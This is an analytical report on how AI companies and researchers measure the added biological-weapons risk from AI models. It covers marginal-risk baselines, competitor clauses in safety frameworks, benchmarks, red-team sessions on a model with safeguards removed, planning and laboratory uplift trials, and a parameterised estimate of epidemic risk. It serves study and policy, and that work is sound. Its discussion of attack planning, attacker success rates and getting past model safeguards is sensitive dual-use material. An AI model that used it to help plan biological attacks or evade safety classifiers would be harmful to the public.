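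Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. After establishing this baseline, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, then considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, because defenders can also use AI. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties.

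When Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven studies of different types of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. The biosecurity study left out four steps, including the existing risk. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but that it doesn't demonstrate a higher marginal risk on its own. Using the same method, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

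In biology, the method requires an estimate of the existing risk, which nobody has. An uplift trial supplies part of the evidence that AI adds to the risk, but it can't supply that estimate. Readers can also wrongly conclude that the risk is low because evidence of marginal risk is lacking, especially when the available evidence is old. One participant at the Washington meeting said that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

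Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their method can't determine whether a model should be released. It provides no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, or to account for what society loses if a developer withholds a model. It also covers only known types of risk.

The term "marginal risk" soon spread beyond the dispute over open models. Peppin and colleagues cite Kapoor's paper and a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, for the idea. The Frontier Model Forum puts heightened marginal risk first among the features that make a danger suitable for a company's safety framework.

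Companies rely on comparisons even when they say they estimate probability. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But its published tiers for those risks contain no probabilities. A model is in the lowest tier if it offers minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or only minor help to experts, and in the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021.

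### Compared with what?

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with a new model, and researchers have also tested four alternatives.

| What novices use instead | Share who complete the task | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The internet, without AI | 5% | 4 |
| The best model that anyone can download | 12% | 1.7 |
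| The developer's previous model | 18% | 1.1 |
| An expert who answers their questions | 40% | 0.5 |

A company could truthfully report that its model quadruples novices' success, or that it makes them half as successful as a human adviser would.

A comparison with the internet shows whether AI adds anything to what people could already find. In 2023 Soice and colleagues asked small groups of students without scientific training to use chatbots to plan an attack, and concluded that these systems would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. Peppin and colleagues point out that no group used the internet alone, so nobody could tell whether a search engine would have been just as useful. Later studies added an internet-only group. This comparison is harder to run now that search engines show answers written by AI, because researchers have to keep those answers away from that group.

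Developers can compare a model with its predecessor to see whether earlier safety tests still apply, which avoids repeating work. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model hasn't reached the High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no further safeguards, unless there is reason to think they are significantly more capable. This makes sense for a minor update, but the comparison can't establish whether the original model was safe.

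Human experts are a useful comparison because an attacker without training may be unable to find one who will help. OpenAI's middle tier covers, for example, information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts". A high score on an expert's test shows that the model has some of the expert's knowledge, but a novice may not ask the right questions or be able to carry out the answers. The effect on risk also depends on how hard it was to get expert help before the model was available.

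Several developers compare their models with those already available from others. This comparison comes closest to showing what would change if they withheld a release. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Microsoft considers the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including open models. Meta asks whether a model makes possible an outcome that nobody could achieve with existing resources, including other companies' advanced models. Amazon looks for "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools. But if ten companies have equally dangerous models, each can correctly conclude that its own model adds almost no risk, even though together they may have increased the risk greatly.

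Attackers can also combine models. Suppose a task has two difficult steps, and one model helps with the first while another helps with the second. In separate trials, neither model would enable a novice to finish, but a novice who used both might succeed. Participants at the Washington meeting said that real-world risk is hard to judge partly because people can move between models.

### The moving baseline

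If a developer compares each model with the one before, small increases can add up without causing alarm. Suppose that each new model raises novices' chance of success by a tenth relative to the previous model, and that the developer ignores any increase of less than a fifth. Every model would pass, but the chance of success would be 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after 20.

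The increases accumulate faster when companies compare their models with each other's. If four companies each release three models a year, and each model makes novices 10% more likely to succeed than the best model already available, novices' chance of success triples within the year. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". It also warns that one irresponsible developer could release a dangerous model and shift the baseline for everyone else.

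Small steps are also very hard to detect. If 5% of novices succeed with the old model and 5.5% with the new one, researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. After ten such steps, each raising the success rate by a tenth of its previous value, the rate would be 13%, and about 200 people per group would be enough to distinguish it from the original 5%. A company that always compares its latest model with the previous one will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if the total increase is large.

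Evaluators can address this by fixing the baseline at a date, so that a series of small increases counts as one large increase. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, which predates the general use of chatbots. According to the Forum, as of June 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards.

A fixed baseline also has problems. The Forum notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for example, novices in 2026 will do better than novices in 2021 even without a chatbot, and researchers who simply compared the two groups would wrongly credit AI with the improvement. Researchers can avoid this by testing both groups today and giving only one of them AI, but the group without AI would still be using 2026 equipment and much of the 2026 internet. The Forum also argues that a company with a fixed standard could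 fall behind less careful rivals and might be unable to sustain the standard unless the whole industry adopted it.

The choice of baseline should depend on the decision. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the danger needs a baseline from a fixed date before the change began. If it wants to know what withholding one more model would achieve, it needs to compare that model with what attackers could use instead. A developer that makes only the second comparison may be right about every release and still not know how much the overall risk has risen.

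OpenAI uses both baselines at different stages. It classifies a model's ability against the tools of 2021. When an internal committee judges whether the safeguards are adequate, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, equally capable rival models don't change whether a model is classified as High, but they can affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient.

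### When a competitor releases first

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable model without them. OpenAI included such a clause in its framework in April 2025, covering High and Critical models. Before using the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a model, and must judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so these terms may change.

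Google and Anthropic had related provisions in the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed in 2025. Google said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It also reserved the right to adjust security for a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models, provided those models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, but it promised to remain more cautious than that developer and to push for regulation.

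Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

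The argument for these clauses is that safeguards do little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. In that case, one company's safeguards mainly inconvenience biologists with legitimate questions. The argument is strongest when a competitor has published its model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies. If the competitor runs the model on its own servers, it could add safeguards or withdraw the model a month later. A company that had relaxed its own safeguards in the meantime would then be the easiest source of help.

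Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when the company published it. If every company had a clause like this, a single careless release would allow all the others to lower their standards. The promise to stay more protective than the competitor doesn't prevent a large drop. On an invented scale of protection from 0 to 100, a company at 90 could fall to 21 and still keep the promise if its competitor was at 20. The Forum's own suggestion is weaker still, since it would have developers commit to standards at least as stringent as the current industry baseline.

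OpenAI's condition about overall risk is a better protection in principle, but it requires the company to judge whether a change would meaningfully increase a risk that nobody has been able to measure. It would also make that judgement under commercial pressure to match a competitor. An outside body could make the judgement more credible, though it would face the same lack of data.

For catastrophic risks, meeting Google's condition about demonstrated harm is weak evidence that a model is safe. Even a model that raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, would almost certainly have caused no catastrophe by the time Google had to decide.

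### A ratio without a magnitude

In its 2008 review, the National Research Council also objected that the bioterrorism assessment gave only relative results. The Department of Homeland Security had "normalized" its risk scores by dividing them by a constant that it didn't disclose. If one agent scores 100 and another 50, the first is twice as dangerous, but officials can't tell from the scores whether it is expected to kill 1,000 people a year or one person every 1,000 years.

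The committee said this made the results impossible to understand, reproduce or check independently. Normalised scores can also hide changes in overall risk. If the department always chose the constant so that the top agent scored 100, and the risk from every agent doubled between two assessments, every score would stay the same. Officials could use the scores to divide a fixed budget among the agents, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

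The committee accepted that the risks were uncertain and that rough values would be enough. It wrote that decision makers needed only "some sense of the magnitude" of the probabilities and consequences.

The department had the absolute figures and removed them, whereas AI evaluators never had a figure for the yearly risk outside the laboratory. A good uplift trial reports the success rate in both groups, so readers can see the two numbers behind the ratio. Evaluators can't supply the yearly risk by being more open, but they can say which range of baseline risks would justify a decision.

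For example, suppose that AI multiplies the yearly chance of an epidemic by seven, roughly the ratio between Righetti's two central estimates, and that each epidemic kills 2.5 million people. Suppose also that safeguards costing $1 billion a year would remove half of the added risk. The table uses the two ends of Righetti's baseline range and a much lower figure.

| Yearly chance without AI | Expected deaths per year added by AI | Cost of safeguards per death prevented |
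|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.015 | $133 billion |
| 0.02% | 3,000 | $670,000 |
| 1.4% | 210,000 | $9,500 |

The ratio is seven in every row. A government willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death would reject the safeguards in the first row and require them in the other two. It would make the same choices anywhere in Righetti's seventyfold range, which supports the committee's view that a rough magnitude can be enough. It would choose differently only if the baseline were below about 0.0013% a year, or one epidemic every 75,000 years.

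## What do experiments on AI assistance measure, and what do they leave out?

To find out how much an AI system improves an attacker's chances, evaluators have to compare how people perform with it and without it. They can't run the real task, so they use substitutes. The quickest are exam questions that a model answers in minutes, and the most realistic are laboratory trials in which people with no training work for weeks. AI has greatly improved results on written and computer-based tasks. In the one large laboratory trial, novices with AI models from mid-2025 did no better than novices without them, but the trial had too few participants to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

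### Exam questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so a computer can grade every model in the same way. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

They considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common tests. It tests whether someone can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Many of the questions include images, and the answers are not supposed to be on the internet. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts in early 2025, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 56% for its Claude Mythos 5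 model.

The marking may exaggerate this gap. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one and no false ones. Suppose that each question has five statements and that mistakes are independent. An expert who judges 74% of the statements correctly then gets 0.74^5, or 22%, of the questions right, while a model that judges 89% of them correctly gets 56%. A score two and a half times as high could therefore reflect judgement only 1.2 times as reliable. The experts were also handicapped by having only 15 to 30 minutes per question and not being allowed to ask colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

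A test like this is meant to measure whether a model could tell a struggling beginner what to fix, but no beginner takes part. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

Other benchmarks are further from laboratory work. Ho and Berg compare many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark to a science quiz. In part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

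### When every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that evaluators learn little from a higher score. Ho and Berg found that AI systems mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and were close to perfect on most of them by June 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test is not yet saturated, since a score of 56% leaves room for improvement. Evaluators can still use the test to rank models, but they can no longer use it to show that a leading model knows less than an expert.

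A low benchmark score is usually much stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models would beat the experts on some benchmark, and that 60% of harmless models would too. A harmless model is then eight times as likely as a dangerous one to fail (40% against 5%), so failing is good evidence of safety. A dangerous model is only about 1.6 times as likely as a harmless one to pass. Once every new model passes, evaluators get only this weaker evidence.

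Until recently, companies could point to their models' failures on biology benchmarks as evidence of limited risk. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, says benchmarks alone are insufficient for assessing risk now that AI outperforms experts on most of those in biology.

### Experts who probe a model

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they receive. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used biological defence specialists from inside and outside the company, who mostly tested an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Two biology experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. Reviewers complained that it favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that its initial plans were optimistic and they repeatedly had to make it revise them.

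An expert testing a model can pursue a weakness for hours, which a fixed exam doesn't allow, but the expert also contributes knowledge. Anthropic reports that the model's laboratory instructions stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and that it occasionally made mistakes that would have been catastrophic if uncaught. These sessions show roughly what a skilled user can get out of a model, but they reveal much less about what a novice would get. The experts' ratings can also be generous. Red-teamers graded the scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible, whereas stress-testing exposed critical gaps in all five plans from a separate trial.

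The strongest evidence of expert-level help came from a harmless exercise in protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them experts in plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using AI. After 16 hours, two of the three teams without a plant-disease expert had outperformed all three teams with one. Anthropic suggests that access to the model had removed the plant-disease experts' advantage.

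That may be right, but there were only six teams. If the two types of team were equally good, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). If each specialist team were still twice as likely as each generalist team to win any given place, this would happen one time in twelve. The result is therefore only 2.4 times as likely if the two types were equally good. All six teams also had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce the same plans, but nobody tested this.

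### Plans on paper

A planning trial adds a comparison group. Some participants have AI and the internet, others have only the internet, and graders score both groups' plans.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial of this type, which tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant. RAND, an American research organisation, published a similar study the same month in which 36 people planned attacks, some of them using one of two AI models. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was significant.

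OpenAI gave its participants a research version of its model that refused fewer requests, while RAND's participants used ordinary public versions and had trouble with refusals. RAND therefore measured the combined effect of the models' knowledge and their safeguards. Models have improved so much since then that both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside experts graded it. The internet-only group averaged 25%, while the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly 63%. The trial contributed to the company's decision to add safeguards.

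Ho and Berg object that outsiders can't tell what these percentages mean, because Anthropic didn't publish the grading scheme. They also ask how a group could have reached the fivefold uplift that Anthropic treated as significant, since five times 25% is 125%. It makes sense to keep the details of the scheme secret, because they could show an attacker what a good plan contains, but publishing the range of possible scores wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

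The other weakness is that the groups are small. With nine people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, meaning the average participant with AI does better than 92% of those without. With 25 in each group, the detectable difference falls to about 0.8 standard deviations, which is still a large effect. Because trials this small can miss substantial effects, a non-significant result rules out very little, though a significant one is still informative.

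Planning trials with 2026 models have also found uplift. Anthropic ran two with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with AI scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable. With Claude Mythos 5, the company tested five teams that each combined a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user. All of their plans had critical gaps, although the teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages.

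A written plan is a proxy for the planning stage of an attack. Graders have to judge whether the plan would work, because nobody can test it, and they may also reward polish. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often had step-by-step lists. These differences can raise a grade without improving the science, and can show a grader which group wrote the answer.

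### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave novices benchmark questions and computer tasks that have correct answers, which avoided the need to grade plans. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computer task each. Participants with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and compare the models' answers.

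AI improved novices' results on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. But novices generally had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the experts had at most half an hour per question, so the comparison between novices with and without AI is more reliable than the one between novices and experts.

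Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall effect as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio exaggerates the change in the success rate unless success is rare. Here accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, or 1.6 times as high.

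The exception among the eight was a long virology exercise, in which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. All the participants had received the main scientific paper behind the exercise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore didn't have to search for information, only understand it. This would mean that some of the benefit of AI elsewhere comes from helping novices find information. The explanation is tentative because the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

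On many tasks, AI models working alone beat novices who were using AI. The best model scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench without human help, while novices with AI averaged 42.2%. The novices sometimes rejected the AI's correct answers or asked it poor questions. A capability test of the model alone can therefore give quite different results from an uplift trial on the same questions, even when no laboratory work is involved.

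### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work so far. Forecasters had tried to predict its result. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or lasted only a short time.

The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area, four-fifths of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. From late June to late August 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

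The study had five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that models how a virus is made. Participants had safety training but no scientific guidance. They received a list of goals and had to work out the methods themselves, choosing materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and the researchers registered the main outcome in advance so that they couldn't choose a more striking one later.

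Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant in the full sample. The largest difference was 68.8% against 55.3%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference widened to 79.7% against 62.5% and became significant. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because even if it had no effect on any of the four tasks that the researchers tested separately, there would be a 19% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95^4), assuming the tests were independent.

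Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of these steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group. The steps are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because people who complete one step of a task have a chance to complete the next, so a group that starts better will tend to stay ahead. The finding still suggests that AI helped people begin the tasks, which a count of finishers would miss.

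### What nine successes can show

The trial's main result depends on just nine people who succeeded, four of them in the AI group. The groups were almost equal in size, so if AI made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group. The chance of exactly four coming from the AI group would then be 25%, the same as the chance of four heads in nine coin tosses. If AI had doubled the success rate, about two-thirds of the successes should have come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four would be 10%.

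The result is therefore about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled novices' success rate, and about six times as likely as if AI tripled it. Somebody who thought before the trial that AI probably tripled success has good reason to reconsider, but somebody who expected a doubling need not change their mind much. The 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 supports the same conclusion, since the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

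Researchers use statistical power to describe how likely a trial is to detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For two groups with success rates p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, but it would still require about 340 people per group.

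| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Three of the rows show a doubling, yet the number of people needed rises almost thirtyfold as success becomes rarer. This makes realistic trials a problem, because harder tasks and the extra steps a real attacker would face reduce the number of successes, and then even a large effect is hard to detect.

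Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be easier, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completing the sequence. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But only 6.6% of the internet group completed it. At that rate, they calculated, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of two (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of three (a rise to about 17%).

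To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate is about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated chance that AI helps at all is about 85%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.3 times (0.69 to 2.35). These estimates use much more information than the nine successes alone, but they depend on assumptions about how the tasks resemble each other, and the researchers chose the model after seeing the results. The best guess is a modest benefit, but it is quite possible that AI doesn't help. A benefit as large as the 2.5 times in Anthropic's planning trial is unlikely but not excluded.

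METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with two groups of 430 would cost about $11 million, though the actual cost would be lower because many costs are fixed. That is a large sum for an academic study, but not for the companies that build these models. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since four people worked on the project for over a year.

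### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The result fits the argument, made by Vogel and others about earlier bioweapons scares, that laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can learn by reading. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do something. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues checked for a relationship. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became somewhat less confident in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

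But there is another explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. They concentrated on choosing the right starting materials for one of the core tasks, a step that required no manual skill and that AI ought to have been good at.

The original analysis made failures of laboratory skill look more common than they were. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 had requested the correct ones, and only 12 of those completed the task, a success rate of 21%. But the notebooks showed that many people had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on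 part was up to 41%.

If a better model had led all 60 people to the right choice, and they had then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, since those 29 were probably more capable in other ways too, and it covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence. Still, the next model can correct wrong answers, though not a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly written questions.

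Researchers tested the newer models' advice but did not run a new laboratory trial with novices. No one has yet published such a trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence from human trials of hands-on work is more than a year old.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a second article by SecureBio scientists (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak), goes further and argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial gives this argument some support. Even without AI, more than half of the novices managed one task that the organisers had expected to be hard because of the hands-on skill involved. But novices rarely managed all three core tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable barrier for people working alone for eight weeks.

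### Volunteers and attackers

Even a trial with thousands of people would differ from an attack in ways that statistics can't correct. Hong and colleagues recruited mostly students, who answered an advertisement and received an hourly wage. An attacker might be far more determined, or less able. The trial also excluded anyone with real laboratory experience, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

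Participants had at most 156 hours of sessions each and weren't allowed to study the subject at home. An attacker could spend years on the work, recover from mistakes and learn to use AI better. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although models could have used pictures to help diagnose a failed experiment. These limits probably make the measured uplift too low. But an attacker with unlimited time might also learn more from the internet and textbooks, which would reduce the advantage of having AI.

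The laboratory made the work easier in other ways, because it was fully equipped and stocked, and participants didn't have to set it up, buy anything or avoid attention. They also did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. Both groups therefore probably succeeded more often than an attacker starting from nothing would. It is unclear how this affects the ratio between the groups. If AI is good at helping people obtain equipment, leaving out that stage hides some of its effect. If AI doesn't help with that stage, the trial omits an obstacle that would stop most people with or without it.

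The models also became outdated quickly. According to METR, developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. The AI group received two of them, one after six weeks and the other in the final week, so the mix of models it used changed during the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't wait for a trial of this length. METR proposes running one about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once the model's parameters are public.

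Safeguards complicate the comparison further. In the laboratory trial, the developers had switched off the classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the public version might have refused to help. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, but their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse goes too far. Their participants were answering exam questions, which look much more innocent than a request for help with an attack, and those who didn't mention refusals had not necessarily overcome any.

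Who funds and runs a trial may also matter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, and Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors. Hong and colleagues say that the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The trial's advance registration and blind judging of samples are better reasons to trust the result than that assurance.

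### Whether imperfect tests are worth running

Ho and Berg looked at the biological tests of eight AI developers as of June 2025. They found no published information about whether four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, ran any. Anthropic described ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and a smaller model released with it. Companies seldom ran each other's private tests, so readers could compare their models only on public benchmarks, which were mostly saturated. Readers also had to trust the companies, which have a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly for dangers that would delay a release.

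Ho and Berg's main complaint was that the tests left out manual skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the real obstacles. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they didn't conclude that the danger was small, because the tests covered a good part of the process, the models did well on that part, and the physical obstacles might be less important than sceptics think. They therefore agreed with Anthropic that nobody could rule the danger out.

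The laboratory trial has since filled some of the gap described above, and it led many forecasters to lower their estimates. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial, but METR warns against treating such a trial as a replacement for all other tests. Policymakers should consider all the evidence, since each test makes up for a different weakness in the others.

Combining tests is sound advice as long as their weaknesses differ. Suppose that each of three tests is twice as likely to raise an alarm about a dangerous model as about a harmless one. If their errors are independent, all three alarms are eight times as likely with a dangerous model (2 × 2 × 2). If the tests all share the same flaw, the second and third add nothing, and the alarms are still only twice as likely. A benchmark, a red-team session and a planning trial all measure knowledge and reasoning on paper, so their agreement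 about a model is weaker evidence than it looks. A laboratory trial is the most expensive test, but its errors have less in common with the others', so one laboratory result adds more evidence than another high score on a virology exam.

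## Can a test result be converted into a risk figure?

Tests of AI assistance produce scores and success rates, but an official deciding on safeguards wants to know how much more likely an epidemic has become. To convert one into the other, an analyst has to estimate how many people might attack, how many would succeed and how many people would die. Righetti has done this for one kind of attack and concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise about sevenfold. Only about a third of that increase comes from the laboratory result, and the rest comes from assumptions that the trial wouldn't test.

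### An imagined trial and six parameters

The scenario covers only epidemics caused by people acting alone, and the test results are hypothetical. In one imagined trial, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 STEM graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, graduates with AI write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average. RAND's teams with only the internet had averaged 3.5 on the same scale.

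Righetti then multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic.

"People" means those with the relevant education and enough money to try. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a virus if nobody interfered, and operational success is the share of those who would also get past real-world obstacles such as the police. Willingness is how many would try in a given year. The last two parameters cover what happens after a release. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, science graduates and others.

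### Where the numbers come from

Righetti grades the evidence for each parameter. The highest grades go to the evidence for the number of people, which is estimated by scaling American degree statistics up to the world, and for deaths, where records of natural epidemics offer a guide. A high grade for deaths is generous, because a few enormous epidemics dominate any average.

The evidence on operational success is of medium quality. Terrorists succeeded in 45% of 581 recorded attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, while two of 32 plots against American presidents injured their target. These rates range from 6% to 78%, so the estimate depends mostly on which crime one thinks an attack would resemble.

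Righetti gives the other three parameters the lowest grade. The experts interviewed disagreed about laboratory success. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could manage with online resources. Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at how long past terrorists had prepared, and checked the pattern against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Righetti expects 32% of those who put in a month of work to last three months, and 8% to last a year. An AI system that helped only people who persisted for a year would therefore not help most potential attackers.

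Willingness is even harder to estimate. Counting past terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic weapon gives about 0.01 attempts a year per million people. Using the rate of plots against American presidents gives about 0.1. Survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100, and Righetti settled on 0.03. Outside researchers probably can't improve this estimate much, though governments with secret records of failed plots may be able to.

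Righetti relied heavily on private conversations with experts to estimate a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and left out some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to take the estimate largely on trust.

### Multiplying the table by hand

The table below shows the arithmetic behind the main result. An arrow marks a value that Righetti changes when AI passes both tests, and the last row is the product of the four above it.

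| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past real-world obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
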